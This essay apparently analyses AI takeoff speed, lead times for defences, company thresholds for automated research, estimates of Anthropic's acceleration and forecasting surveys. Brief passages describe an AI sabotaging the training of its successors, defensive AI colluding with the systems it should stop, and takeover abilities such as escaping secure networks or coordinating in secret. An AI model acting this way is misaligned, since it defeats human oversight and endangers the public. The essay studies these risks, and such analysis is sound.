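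Cotra and Narayanan debated the same issue in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly for their own research, so that people outside would feel its effects suddenly. Narayanan answered that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies, and said that slow takeoff was "core to my thinking". Cotra then pointed out that AI can't replace every worker until the most conservative employers adopt it, but the first disaster could happen before then. She was especially worried about harmful and illegitimate uses, which regulation and customers' preferences would do less to restrain. Her point seems to deserve more weight than any survey of average use, because one reckless laboratory or criminal group could be enough to cause a disaster.

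Much of his confidence depends on his forecast of a slow takeoff, in which the outside world changes slowly, and this suggests that he does not consider speed harmless. *AI as Normal Technology* concedes that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too rapidly for regulators to intervene in time. One can reject the "normal technology" view without expecting a fast takeoff. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

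### Three dangers of an intelligence explosion

GovAI describes three ways an intelligence explosion could make AI more dangerous: society could fail to keep up, people could lose oversight of AI development, and checks on power could erode. The first depends most directly on speed. If dangerous capabilities arrive years earlier than they otherwise would, people have less time to prevent the harm or adapt to it.

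Speed matters most when AI accelerates a threat more than the defence against it. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. The order in which capabilities arrive can make the mismatch worse, for example if AI becomes good at biology before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

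Forethought gives a more general version of this argument. Faster technological change can leave people less prepared because they continue to think, talk and learn at their usual pace. If every process in history, including human thought, went ten times as fast, the same events would happen in the same order and nobody would be worse prepared. Forethought compares speeding up technology alone to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

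If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

Institutions have fixed schedules too. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' public notice of its advisory meetings, and it held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. Designing vaccines faster with AI would not shorten the notice period. Even so, Forethought doesn't conclude that faster progress would be worse overall, since it could also bring cures and other benefits sooner.

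Cybersecurity may be an exception, because AI can speed up both attack and defence. GovAI thinks the two could keep pace with each other, but that human organisations might still slow the defenders down. For instance, an AI might repair a flaw in minutes while a hospital waited days for a safe time to restart its equipment. Narayanan wants researchers to measure the balance between attack and defence directly. He recommends reviving the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA held until 2016. In it, automated systems attacked one another and defended themselves, and had to respond within seconds.

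The second danger, loss of oversight, comes mainly from automation. As AI does more of the research, people could lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems, and a system with harmful aims could sabotage the training of its successors. This could happen even if a shortage of chips kept progress at today's pace. If a hardware overhang caused a fast takeoff, on the other hand, people might still be doing all the research. Speed would make oversight harder by leaving less time to examine each new system, but a company that automates its research has reason to worry even if progress doesn't accelerate.

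Both the speed of AI progress and the capabilities themselves can concentrate power. Suppose one country is three months ahead of another. If both speed up tenfold and stay three months apart, the lead is worth 30 months of progress at today's pace, which might be enough to overcome the other's defences. The rival might attack first to prevent this. Separately, a government that uses AI to run the state needs fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

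The spread of AI could help preserve these checks. GovAI cites a finding that openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. But if progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, those models would be behind by as much progress as now takes 40 months. The lag might well shrink, though, since followers would also have better AI to help them.

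GovAI presents all three dangers as uncertain. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman at most other things, which would give society more time to respond. Experiments, supply chains and regulation might also keep the development of new technologies slow even if AI improves quickly. And AI could accelerate safety research as well as the development of new capabilities.

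### The same list with different dates

A hypothetical example shows how much timing can matter. Suppose AI first becomes able to help a trained biologist make a known, dangerous virus, and officials treat this as a warning. They fear an AI that can guide a complete novice through the same work. Their defence is a vaccine, which takes 24 months from the warning to design, manufacture and give to the public.

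| | Slower progress | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Warning capability | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Dangerous capability | Month 36 | Month 6 |
| Vaccination complete | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| Result | 12 months to spare | 18 months of exposure |

Both columns contain the same capabilities in the same order. If the chance of a serious attack by a novice is 2% in each month of exposure, the faster path carries about a 30% chance of one before vaccination is complete. On the slower path, the public is already protected when novices gain the ability. The calculation is simple:

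months of exposure = time to build the defence − time from warning to danger

A negative result means there is time to spare. If AI made everything six times as fast, the dangerous capability would arrive after six months and the defence after four, leaving two months to spare. The 18 months of exposure arise because AI speeds up only the threat.

AI would probably speed up part of the defence. Suppose designing and testing the vaccine takes six of the 24 months, and making and delivering it takes the other 18. If AI made design and testing ten times as fast, the total would fall to 18.6 months, and the public would be exposed for 12.6 months instead of 18. Even if design and testing were instant, the public would still be exposed for a year.

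The example also shows why Carlsmith is right not to rely on slow progress. If officials ignore the warning for 15 months, vaccination finishes in month 39, and even the slower path has three months of exposure. But on the faster path, acting promptly can't prevent exposure, because officials would have to start 18 months before the warning.

There might be no separate warning. Cotra and Narayanan discussed a hypothetical trial showing that AI could talk high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that regular testing would reveal the danger earlier, so that governments could respond gradually. Cotra asked what should happen if, by bad luck, the first trial gave this result. In the example, the time from warning to danger would then be zero, and the public would be exposed for the full 24 months. Annual tests could have a similar result, because a six-month gap between the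 warning and the danger could easily fall between two of them.

### Years of progress per year

People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about whether the real gaps will be closer to 36 months or six. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests a measure that captures much of this disagreement. She imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years or so, those fields would make in each calendar year.

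The rate of progress greatly affects how soon a given technology arrives. Getting from the technology of 2028 to what people would otherwise have had in 2100 requires 72 years of progress at the normal rate. If each calendar year brings 1.5 years of progress, this takes 48 years. At ten years of progress per year, roughly the rate in Forethought's "century in a decade", it takes about seven years. At 100 years per year, it takes less than nine months.

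Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect a number near the low end, even if they think AGI is only a few years away. In the fast view she describes, AI improves itself beyond human understanding within months, then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. In her "slow" view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years, but the feedback loop depends on AI first automating physical work such as making chips.

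She argues that this number underlies many other disputes. A country six months ahead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if that lead gave it weapons centuries ahead of its rivals', but the same lead might matter little if automated science only makes research modestly faster. The number also affects how plausible it is that AI could wipe out humanity and survive without people to maintain its hardware.

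Her explanation fits the debate with Narayanan well. She told him that they differed most on how quickly, and with how little warning, the risks might emerge. He had earlier called the speed of the transition a key point of disagreement. He also said that evidence from inside AI companies could substantially change his views, for instance if AI systems were leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money.

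But Narayanan and Cotra could have agreed on how many years of progress would happen each year and still disagreed about defence and about how to respond to a dangerous capability. Narayanan thought defenders would probably keep the advantage if they strengthened their defences against steadily stronger systems. Cotra was less sure, because the AI systems used for defence might cooperate with the ones they were supposed to stop. Even in the smallpox case, where the capability had already arrived, Narayanan preferred to screen the materials needed to make the virus. He would accept some version of a pause only if the evidence was compelling and attackers couldn't get equally capable open models.

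Like world output, the measure gives poor early warning. Cotra notes that, on the fast view, physical technology might barely speed up until AI was already vastly superhuman. Cyberattacks don't require new batteries or robots, so the harm from them could grow while the measure stayed close to one. The measure is more useful for comparing people's expectations than for government monitoring.

### Can lead times replace takeoff speed?

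The lead-time example suggests a way to account for speed without an overall forecast of takeoff. For each capability on a list, an analyst could estimate when the first warning will appear, how long after that the danger will arrive, and how long the defence will take. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's call for measures of the offence-defence balance in each domain. Narayanan also pressed Cotra to name specific risks and to propose something observable that would change continuously as each risk grew.

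For many purposes, this is better than a single speed. A hospital needs to know its own margin, which it can't learn from a forecast that takeoff will last three years. Forethought also expects AI to speed up mathematics more than drug development, and a single number would hide such differences.

But the time between a warning capability and a dangerous one is a small takeoff that starts at the first capability and ends at the second. An account that adds lead times therefore still uses the concept of takeoff, but applies it separately to each domain. The advantage is that people can test whether an AI has reached either level without deciding what counts as human-level intelligence.

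It works less well when one advance speeds up all the others. The table below uses invented times, in months. The last column shows what happens if AI progress triples in speed while the defences take as long as before.

| Danger | Time from warning to danger | Time to build the defence | Time to spare | Time to spare if AI progress triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on hospital networks | 12 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
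| A virus made by novices | 30 | 24 | 6 | −14 |
| AI research that people can't oversee | 24 | 18 | 6 | −10 |

All three defences are ready in time at first, but all are late after the acceleration. An analyst who estimated each row separately might have given each defence a 20% chance of being late and concluded that the chance of all three being late was less than 1%. If the defences would be late mainly because AI research speeds up, the true probability could be close to 20%.

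It is also worse if the defences fail at the same time than if they fail separately. The same officials may have to deal with all three dangers at once, and a pandemic is harder to manage when hospital computers are down. The times in the third column would then be too optimistic, since they are based on each defence having enough staff and money regardless of what else is going wrong.

The analyst could fix the table by adding a rule that shortens all the times from warning to danger if AI takes over most AI research. The rule could shorten the time for hacking more than the time for biology, for example. But she would still need to estimate how much AI research will accelerate and when, which is a large part of what takeoff models try to do. She would also need that estimate for dangers nobody has listed, because the table has no times for them.

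## Can a capability threshold include speed?

Some developers include the acceleration of AI research in their capability thresholds. They treat AI research automation as a dangerous capability, and one sign that AI has reached the threshold is that progress speeds up, for example to twice its previous rate. Other people define capability levels without reference to speed and measure the time between two of them.

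### Thresholds for automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define thresholds for AI research in safety policies such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed two more in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. The company definitions in the table date from early 2025.

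| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | Speed required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "dramatic acceleration" | In one year, the effective compute behind the world's best model grows as much as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024 | Twofold |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None stated |
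| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months | Fivefold, for the second route |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | "Substantial" |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | None stated |
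| Workshop, Threshold One | Giving up AI agents would cost a company more productivity than laying off half its researchers and engineers | None stated |
| Workshop, Threshold Two | AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help | Within about a year |

OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's automation level describe abilities, so a company can test for them by giving a model research tasks. Acceleration depends on the company as well as the model, so no one could predict it by testing only the model. Suppose two companies use the same model, but one has so few chips that its researchers wait weeks to run each experiment. The model might barely change the pace of progress at that company and double it at the other.

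If the faster pace has to last several months, a company also can't confirm that a model has reached the threshold until the model has spent those months helping to build its successors. OpenAI's Critical level partly avoids this problem because a superhuman research scientist would qualify immediately, without waiting for the fivefold speed-up.

AI agents pass Threshold One if working without them would slow a company's progress more than laying off half its researchers and engineers would. If the layoffs would cut progress by 30%, for example, the agents must make progress more than 1.4 times as fast as it would be without them (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Clymer and colleagues describe this as AI automating "most" internal research and engineering, but a company could pass the threshold while people still led most of the work.

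Threshold Two is closer to a takeoff, since it limits the time AI takes to go from one level to a much higher one, which is enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. AI agents would have to reach that level with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with general technical skills could give. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross this threshold, because rapid and cheap improvement through software alone might not happen.

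They don't propose a metric for it either. A developer can notice that improvement has stopped, but predicting whether a gradual trend will continue for another year is much harder. They also say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A developer who waited until AI crossed Threshold Two to start preparing could therefore have catastrophic capabilities a year before the safeguards were ready. The workshop meant its thresholds to help researchers and policymakers discuss the risk, not to trigger action automatically.

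### How would a company establish a doubling?

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and in its recent reports it assesses whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. To conclude that it has, the company has to show that the pace has doubled, that AI caused the doubling and that it has lasted.

Suppose a company scores its models on an index of capabilities. The scores used to rise by 15 points a year and now rise by 30, so the rate of progress has doubled. But if they rose by only 10 points a year in an earlier period, the rate has tripled since then. The result depends on the baseline, and companies could easily choose different ones. Anthropic's 2025 definition used the average for 2018 to 2024, while METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

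The company then has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. In this example, it has also hired more researchers and bought more chips, which alone would have raised progress from 15 points a year to 20. AI is responsible only for the rise from 20 to 30, so it has made progress 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's 2025 definition did not include this correction. Effective compute includes the number of chips, so on a literal reading a company could have met the numerical test mostly by buying more of them.

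Nobody can observe the 20 points, because the company can't rerun the year without AI. It could run controlled trials, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, in which researchers do some randomly chosen tasks without AI. These would show how much faster AI makes each task, but not how much the faster tasks speed up progress. There is also no obvious way to classify chips that run AI researchers. The AI researchers' output depends on both the chips and the AI, so a company could credit the same gain to either.

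Judging whether a speed-up has lasted requires deciding when it began. After announcing its model Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic fitted trend lines to its models' scores. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, which came only two months before Mythos Preview. The larger figure is weak evidence of a lasting change because it rests on a single jump.

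METR later found a 1.9-fold pace over the full year from October 2025 to October 2026. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, as METR guessed, then AI sped up progress about 1.7-fold, which is below two. However, AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers before October 2025. If it had sped them up 1.2-fold by then, the total speedup compared with a world without AI would be 1.7 × 1.2, or just over two. The 1.2 is invented, but it shows how a modest disagreement about the baseline could change whether Anthropic counts as having crossed its threshold.

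### Twice the code, but not twice the progress

Measuring how much code AI writes is much easier than estimating how a company would do without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But progress also depends on work other than writing code.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. Researchers spend 40 hours writing code, 20 reviewing it and 40 choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI doubles the speed of writing code, the project takes 80 hours, so progress is 1.25 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would take 60 hours and progress would be 1.67 times as fast. If being able to generate code instantly led the team to produce twice as much of it for the same project, the review would take 40 hours and the total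 would return to 80.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole process can go.

A very large increase in code can still be evidence that work other than coding has sped up too. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled the connection between Anthropic's code output and its researchers' productivity. If coding used to take half of each project and the other half can't go any faster, instant coding would let a team finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much useful code. If its output of useful code grows eightfold, AI must have sped up some of the other work. But the team may also be writing code that nobody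 would have bothered with before, and counting lines doesn't separate that code from the rest. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Even if AI speeds up all of a researcher's work, overall progress may speed up by much less, because experiments still need chips. The size of this gap is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this to mean that researchers would have to be about 40 times as fast, which it finds very hard to believe. It guesses that five times as fast would be enough, and it interprets the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about eight times.

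The choice greatly affects how to interpret what Anthropic's staff say. According to The Indian Express, METR ran informal polls and interviews in which users of the company's best internal model said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The table converts that figure into progress, assuming that each doubling of researchers' speed multiplies progress by the same amount. For example, if an eightfold speed-up doubles progress, then progress grows with the cube root of researchers' speed, and the cube root of 12 is about 2.3.

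| Speed-up of researchers needed to double progress | Whose estimate | Progress if researchers are 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Redwood Research | 2.9 times as fast |
| 8 times | AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research reads it | 2.3 times as fast |
| 40 times | Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | 1.6 times as fast |

The same answer from staff puts Anthropic above its threshold on two of these estimates and below it on the third. The answer may also be badly wrong. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the small sample, Anthropic's framing of the survey and METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Those doubts also apply to informal polls, including METR's.

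### What Anthropic's automation index measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

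According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other records of its work. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

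The index rose steeply while Anthropic was still saying publicly that AI had not doubled the speed of its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's August risk report as saying that AI had made research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz) reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

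These findings are compatible because the index measures who does the work, while the threshold concerns how fast the company makes progress. Suppose a set of research tasks used to take people 100 hours. Claude now leads tasks that used to take 26 of those hours, and supervising it takes people a tenth as long, or 2.6 hours. It collaborates on tasks that used to take another 64 hours and makes people 1.5 times as fast, so these take 42.7 hours. The remaining tasks still take ten hours. The total is about 55 hours, which makes the research 1.8 times as fast. If collaboration made people twice as fast instead, the total would be about 45 hours and the research would be 2.2 times as fast, but the index score would be the same.

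Both results assume that the work never waits for chips, so the effect on progress would probably be smaller. The index could also rise because Claude does work that nobody did before. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and some were probably trying ideas that people would have considered too minor to test. This work would raise Claude's share without saving anyone time.

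Acceleration can also come from work that Claude doesn't lead. METR found that much of Anthropic's speed-up comes from researchers using AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In May, METR had criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The later evidence supports that criticism and is a good reason to measure acceleration separately from automation.

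### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The private version of the August report expressed less confidence than the public one. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

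METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy. She said it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

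A measurement this uncertain can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company near the threshold can defend saying either that it has crossed it or that it hasn't. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing a range and deciding in advance how likely a doubling must be before it acts. For example, it might act at a 30% chance. OpenAI similarly acted without being certain when it applied its High cyber safeguards to a model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

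Outsiders would find the answer hard to check. Anthropic's fastest progress came from models it had not released, and Mowshowitz notes that including the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The most useful evidence is also the hardest to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason for its redactions, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is sensible, but the redactions also serve Anthropic's interests, since it competes with those developers. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

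Crossing the threshold would not by itself mean that a catastrophe was close. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A twofold acceleration shows how quickly AI is improving, but not how far it is from a dangerous capability. Doubling the pace matters less if that capability is 20 years away than if it is two years away. Anthropic's response is correspondingly limited. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at this threshold the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements in areas such as security and alignment.

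### The time between two capabilities

The LessWrong discussion of "slow takeoff" produced two intervals. The first runs from when officials take notice to when AI is capable of takeover. The second starts when AI can triple research labour and ends when AI outdoes top human scientists at everything they do, though it need not be much smarter than they are.

Whether anyone could time either interval depends on its end points.

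**AI that triples research labour** is hard to recognise for the same reasons as a twofold acceleration, but METR's findings suggest that Anthropic may already have it. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, the three conversion estimates in the table above imply that it has made researchers between 3.4 and 17 times as fast. At the bottom of METR's 95% interval, the lowest estimate falls to 2.2, so Anthropic may not have reached the threshold yet. The definition should also specify whether "triple" means three times as many researchers or the same researchers working three times as fast. Faster researchers would finish each project sooner, whereas extra researchers could get in each other's way.

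A company could test fairly directly for **AI that outdoes top scientists** by taking its best researchers off a set of projects for several months and seeing whether the results got worse. This would be more convincing than a benchmark because it would cover choosing problems and noticing mistakes. It would also be risky, because those researchers are the people best able to notice sabotage. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, so AI doesn't seem to have reached this point yet.

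**Officials taking notice** is a political event whose date depends heavily on who is in office. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" in September 2026. Less than two weeks later he signed the White House accord on superintelligence. One analyst could start the interval with the accord, while another could wait for a law. A planner would do better to use a recorded decision, such as the first emergency order about an AI system, though this captures only part of what "taking notice" means.

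**AI capable of takeover** is the hardest end point to observe. Nobody can safely test the whole ability, so evaluators would have to test parts of it, such as escaping a secure network or coordinating in secret. Whether AI systems are capable of takeover also depends on the world's defences. If governments secured their networks and could shut down data centres quickly, the same systems might no longer be capable of it. This makes the date hard to measure, but officials could also postpone it without slowing AI down. Some people doubt that even superintelligence could take over, and for them the interval may never end.

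An analyst can still use uncertain end points if she gives a range for each. Suppose she thinks AI first tripled research labour between January and June 2026, and will outdo top scientists between March 2027 and December 2028. The shortest possible interval runs from June 2026 to March 2027, which is nine months, and the longest runs from January 2026 to December 2028, which is 35 months. If safeguards for fully automated research take 18 months to build, they may not be ready in time even if work starts the day AI triples research labour, and she probably won't recognise that day until months later.

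## Which description makes better forecasts?

An analyst who plans around the time between two capabilities has to forecast when each will arrive. Capability forecasts like these are easier to check than takeoff forecasts. If someone predicts that AI will complete a three-hour programming task by December, they can look at the results in December. To check a prediction of a two-year takeoff, people have to wait for the takeoff to begin, agree that it has begun, and then wait two more years. But a forecasting question that is easy to check can still mislead people, or become unanswerable before its deadline.

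### Every task or every occupation?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that produced the dates 2047 and 2116. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance that by 2116 they would be able to do the same for every *occupation*.

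An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation. Slow adoption shouldn't account for the gap, although Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as one that includes it, because the instructions for both questions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and researchers checked it, which may be how the mistake got in.)

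Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Grace and colleagues also point out that only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs may have made them more cautious. Nobody knows which explanation is right. If the two questions describe the same event, wording accounts for the entire gap.

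The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years, so the gap isn't a fluke of one sample. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers in the 2016 survey collectively gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years.

Even when the definition stays the same, forecasts vary with the format of the question. Half of the 2023 respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of a milestone. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually ten, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the task milestone, the 50% point was 2040 in the first format and 2057 in the second. This 17-year difference is slightly larger than the ten to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues report for such effects.

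The combined forecast for the task milestone moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Changing a question's format can shift the date by about as much, but both surveys used the same wording, so the researchers probably did change their minds. Surveys like these are better at showing which way opinion is moving than at giving a date.

### How people lose the conditions

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a spring 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about AGI. To count as AGI under the institute's definition, a system has to be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it also has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

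The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, but this assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. An unconditional 50% chance corresponds to a 62.5% chance on the conditional forecast (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the unconditional date is probably in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people. Still, a newspaper that reports "experts expect AGI in 2050" without stating the assumption gives a date several years too early.

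Nobody could test an AI on every occupation, so the Forecasting Research Institute will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panel agree that it exists. This makes the question resolvable, but the forecast becomes one about opinion, which is easy to misread. A forecaster who expects 30% of a panel to conclude that AI progress has been rapid may be almost certain that the majority will conclude otherwise, so her 30% is not the probability of rapid progress. The institute had to revise its first report on the panel because of an error over a question framed this way, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

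### Asking about an intelligence explosion

Grace and colleagues asked about takeoff by having respondents suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought there was "about even chance" that this was broadly correct. They also asked separately about two possible consequences.

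| Event | Chance within 2 years of the task milestone | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than people | 10% | 60% |

The "vastly better" row is close to a forecast of how long a takeoff in Bostrom's sense would last. Someone who gave both of those answers would expect takeoff to last more than two years but probably less than 30.

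These medians have barely changed since 2016. The only difference is that the chance of AI being vastly better within 30 years rose from 50% to 60%. Over the same period, the predicted date for the task milestone became 14 years earlier. Researchers have changed their minds about when human-level AI will arrive but not about what happens next, which is a good reason to treat timelines and takeoff speed separately. The stability of the takeoff answers doesn't show that they are accurate, because the respondents may have seen nothing that would test them.

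In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) instead asked 25 researchers for their reasons, interviewing each for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

The interviewers' definition of an intelligence explosion also differs from the survey's. In theirs, capabilities grow exponentially as AI builds better AI, and past some point the process no longer needs people. They specify no speed, whereas the survey gives a speed and a deadline but doesn't require the process to run without people. If technology advanced 12 times as fast while people still approved each new model, the survey's argument would be correct but there would be no explosion by the interviewers' definition. The reverse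 could be true if AI ran its own development without people but technology as a whole advanced only three times as fast.

Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own. They used "takeoff", "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way, but disagreed about when it would happen and how fast. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought the path was clear, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

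It is hard to know which group to believe. Company researchers have seen progress up close, but their employers benefit from high expectations. Academics have seen many AI promises fail, and some said that colleagues might think them cranks for discussing an explosion. The sample is too limited to settle the question. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of them came through personal connections or recommendations. One author, working alone, also devised the categories for sorting the answers. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how researchers reason about takeoff, but much weaker evidence of how many hold each view.

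When the interviewers asked the researchers what would change their minds, they mostly named capabilities. Eight mentioned progress in coding, for example, and others mentioned AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. A forecasting researcher said that when people try to turn an explosion into a testable threshold, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that motivated it. Forecasting questions have the same problem. People care whether there will be an intelligence explosion by 2035, but they may never agree on the answer. A question about whether AI will write 10,000 lines of correct code has a clear answer, but an explosion could happen either way.

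Secrecy makes this worse. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use. If they are right, the institute's AGI question could stay unresolved even after a company has built such a system, because only commercially available systems count.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon is currently the best-known precise measure of progress. METR finds out how long software tasks take human experts, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, so METR fits a curve to show how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours, though the system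 may finish them much sooner.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter version, with an 80% success rate. In the survey that opened on 20 April 2026, it asked a panel to forecast the longest such horizon by the end of the year and the date when AI would reach eight hours. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The panel included superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on other questions.

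| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December, and a horizon 10% longer would match the experts' forecast. Most of the growth that the panel expected in eight months had happened in under three weeks, though a few people may have answered after seeing the result, because the survey stayed open until 11 May.

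The eight-hour forecasts look even more cautious. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. Sarma and colleagues report that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the 80% horizon doubled at the same rate, it would pass eight hours around September 2027, or sooner if the projection starts from Mythos. The median expert must have either expected a marked slowdown or not reasoned from the trend.

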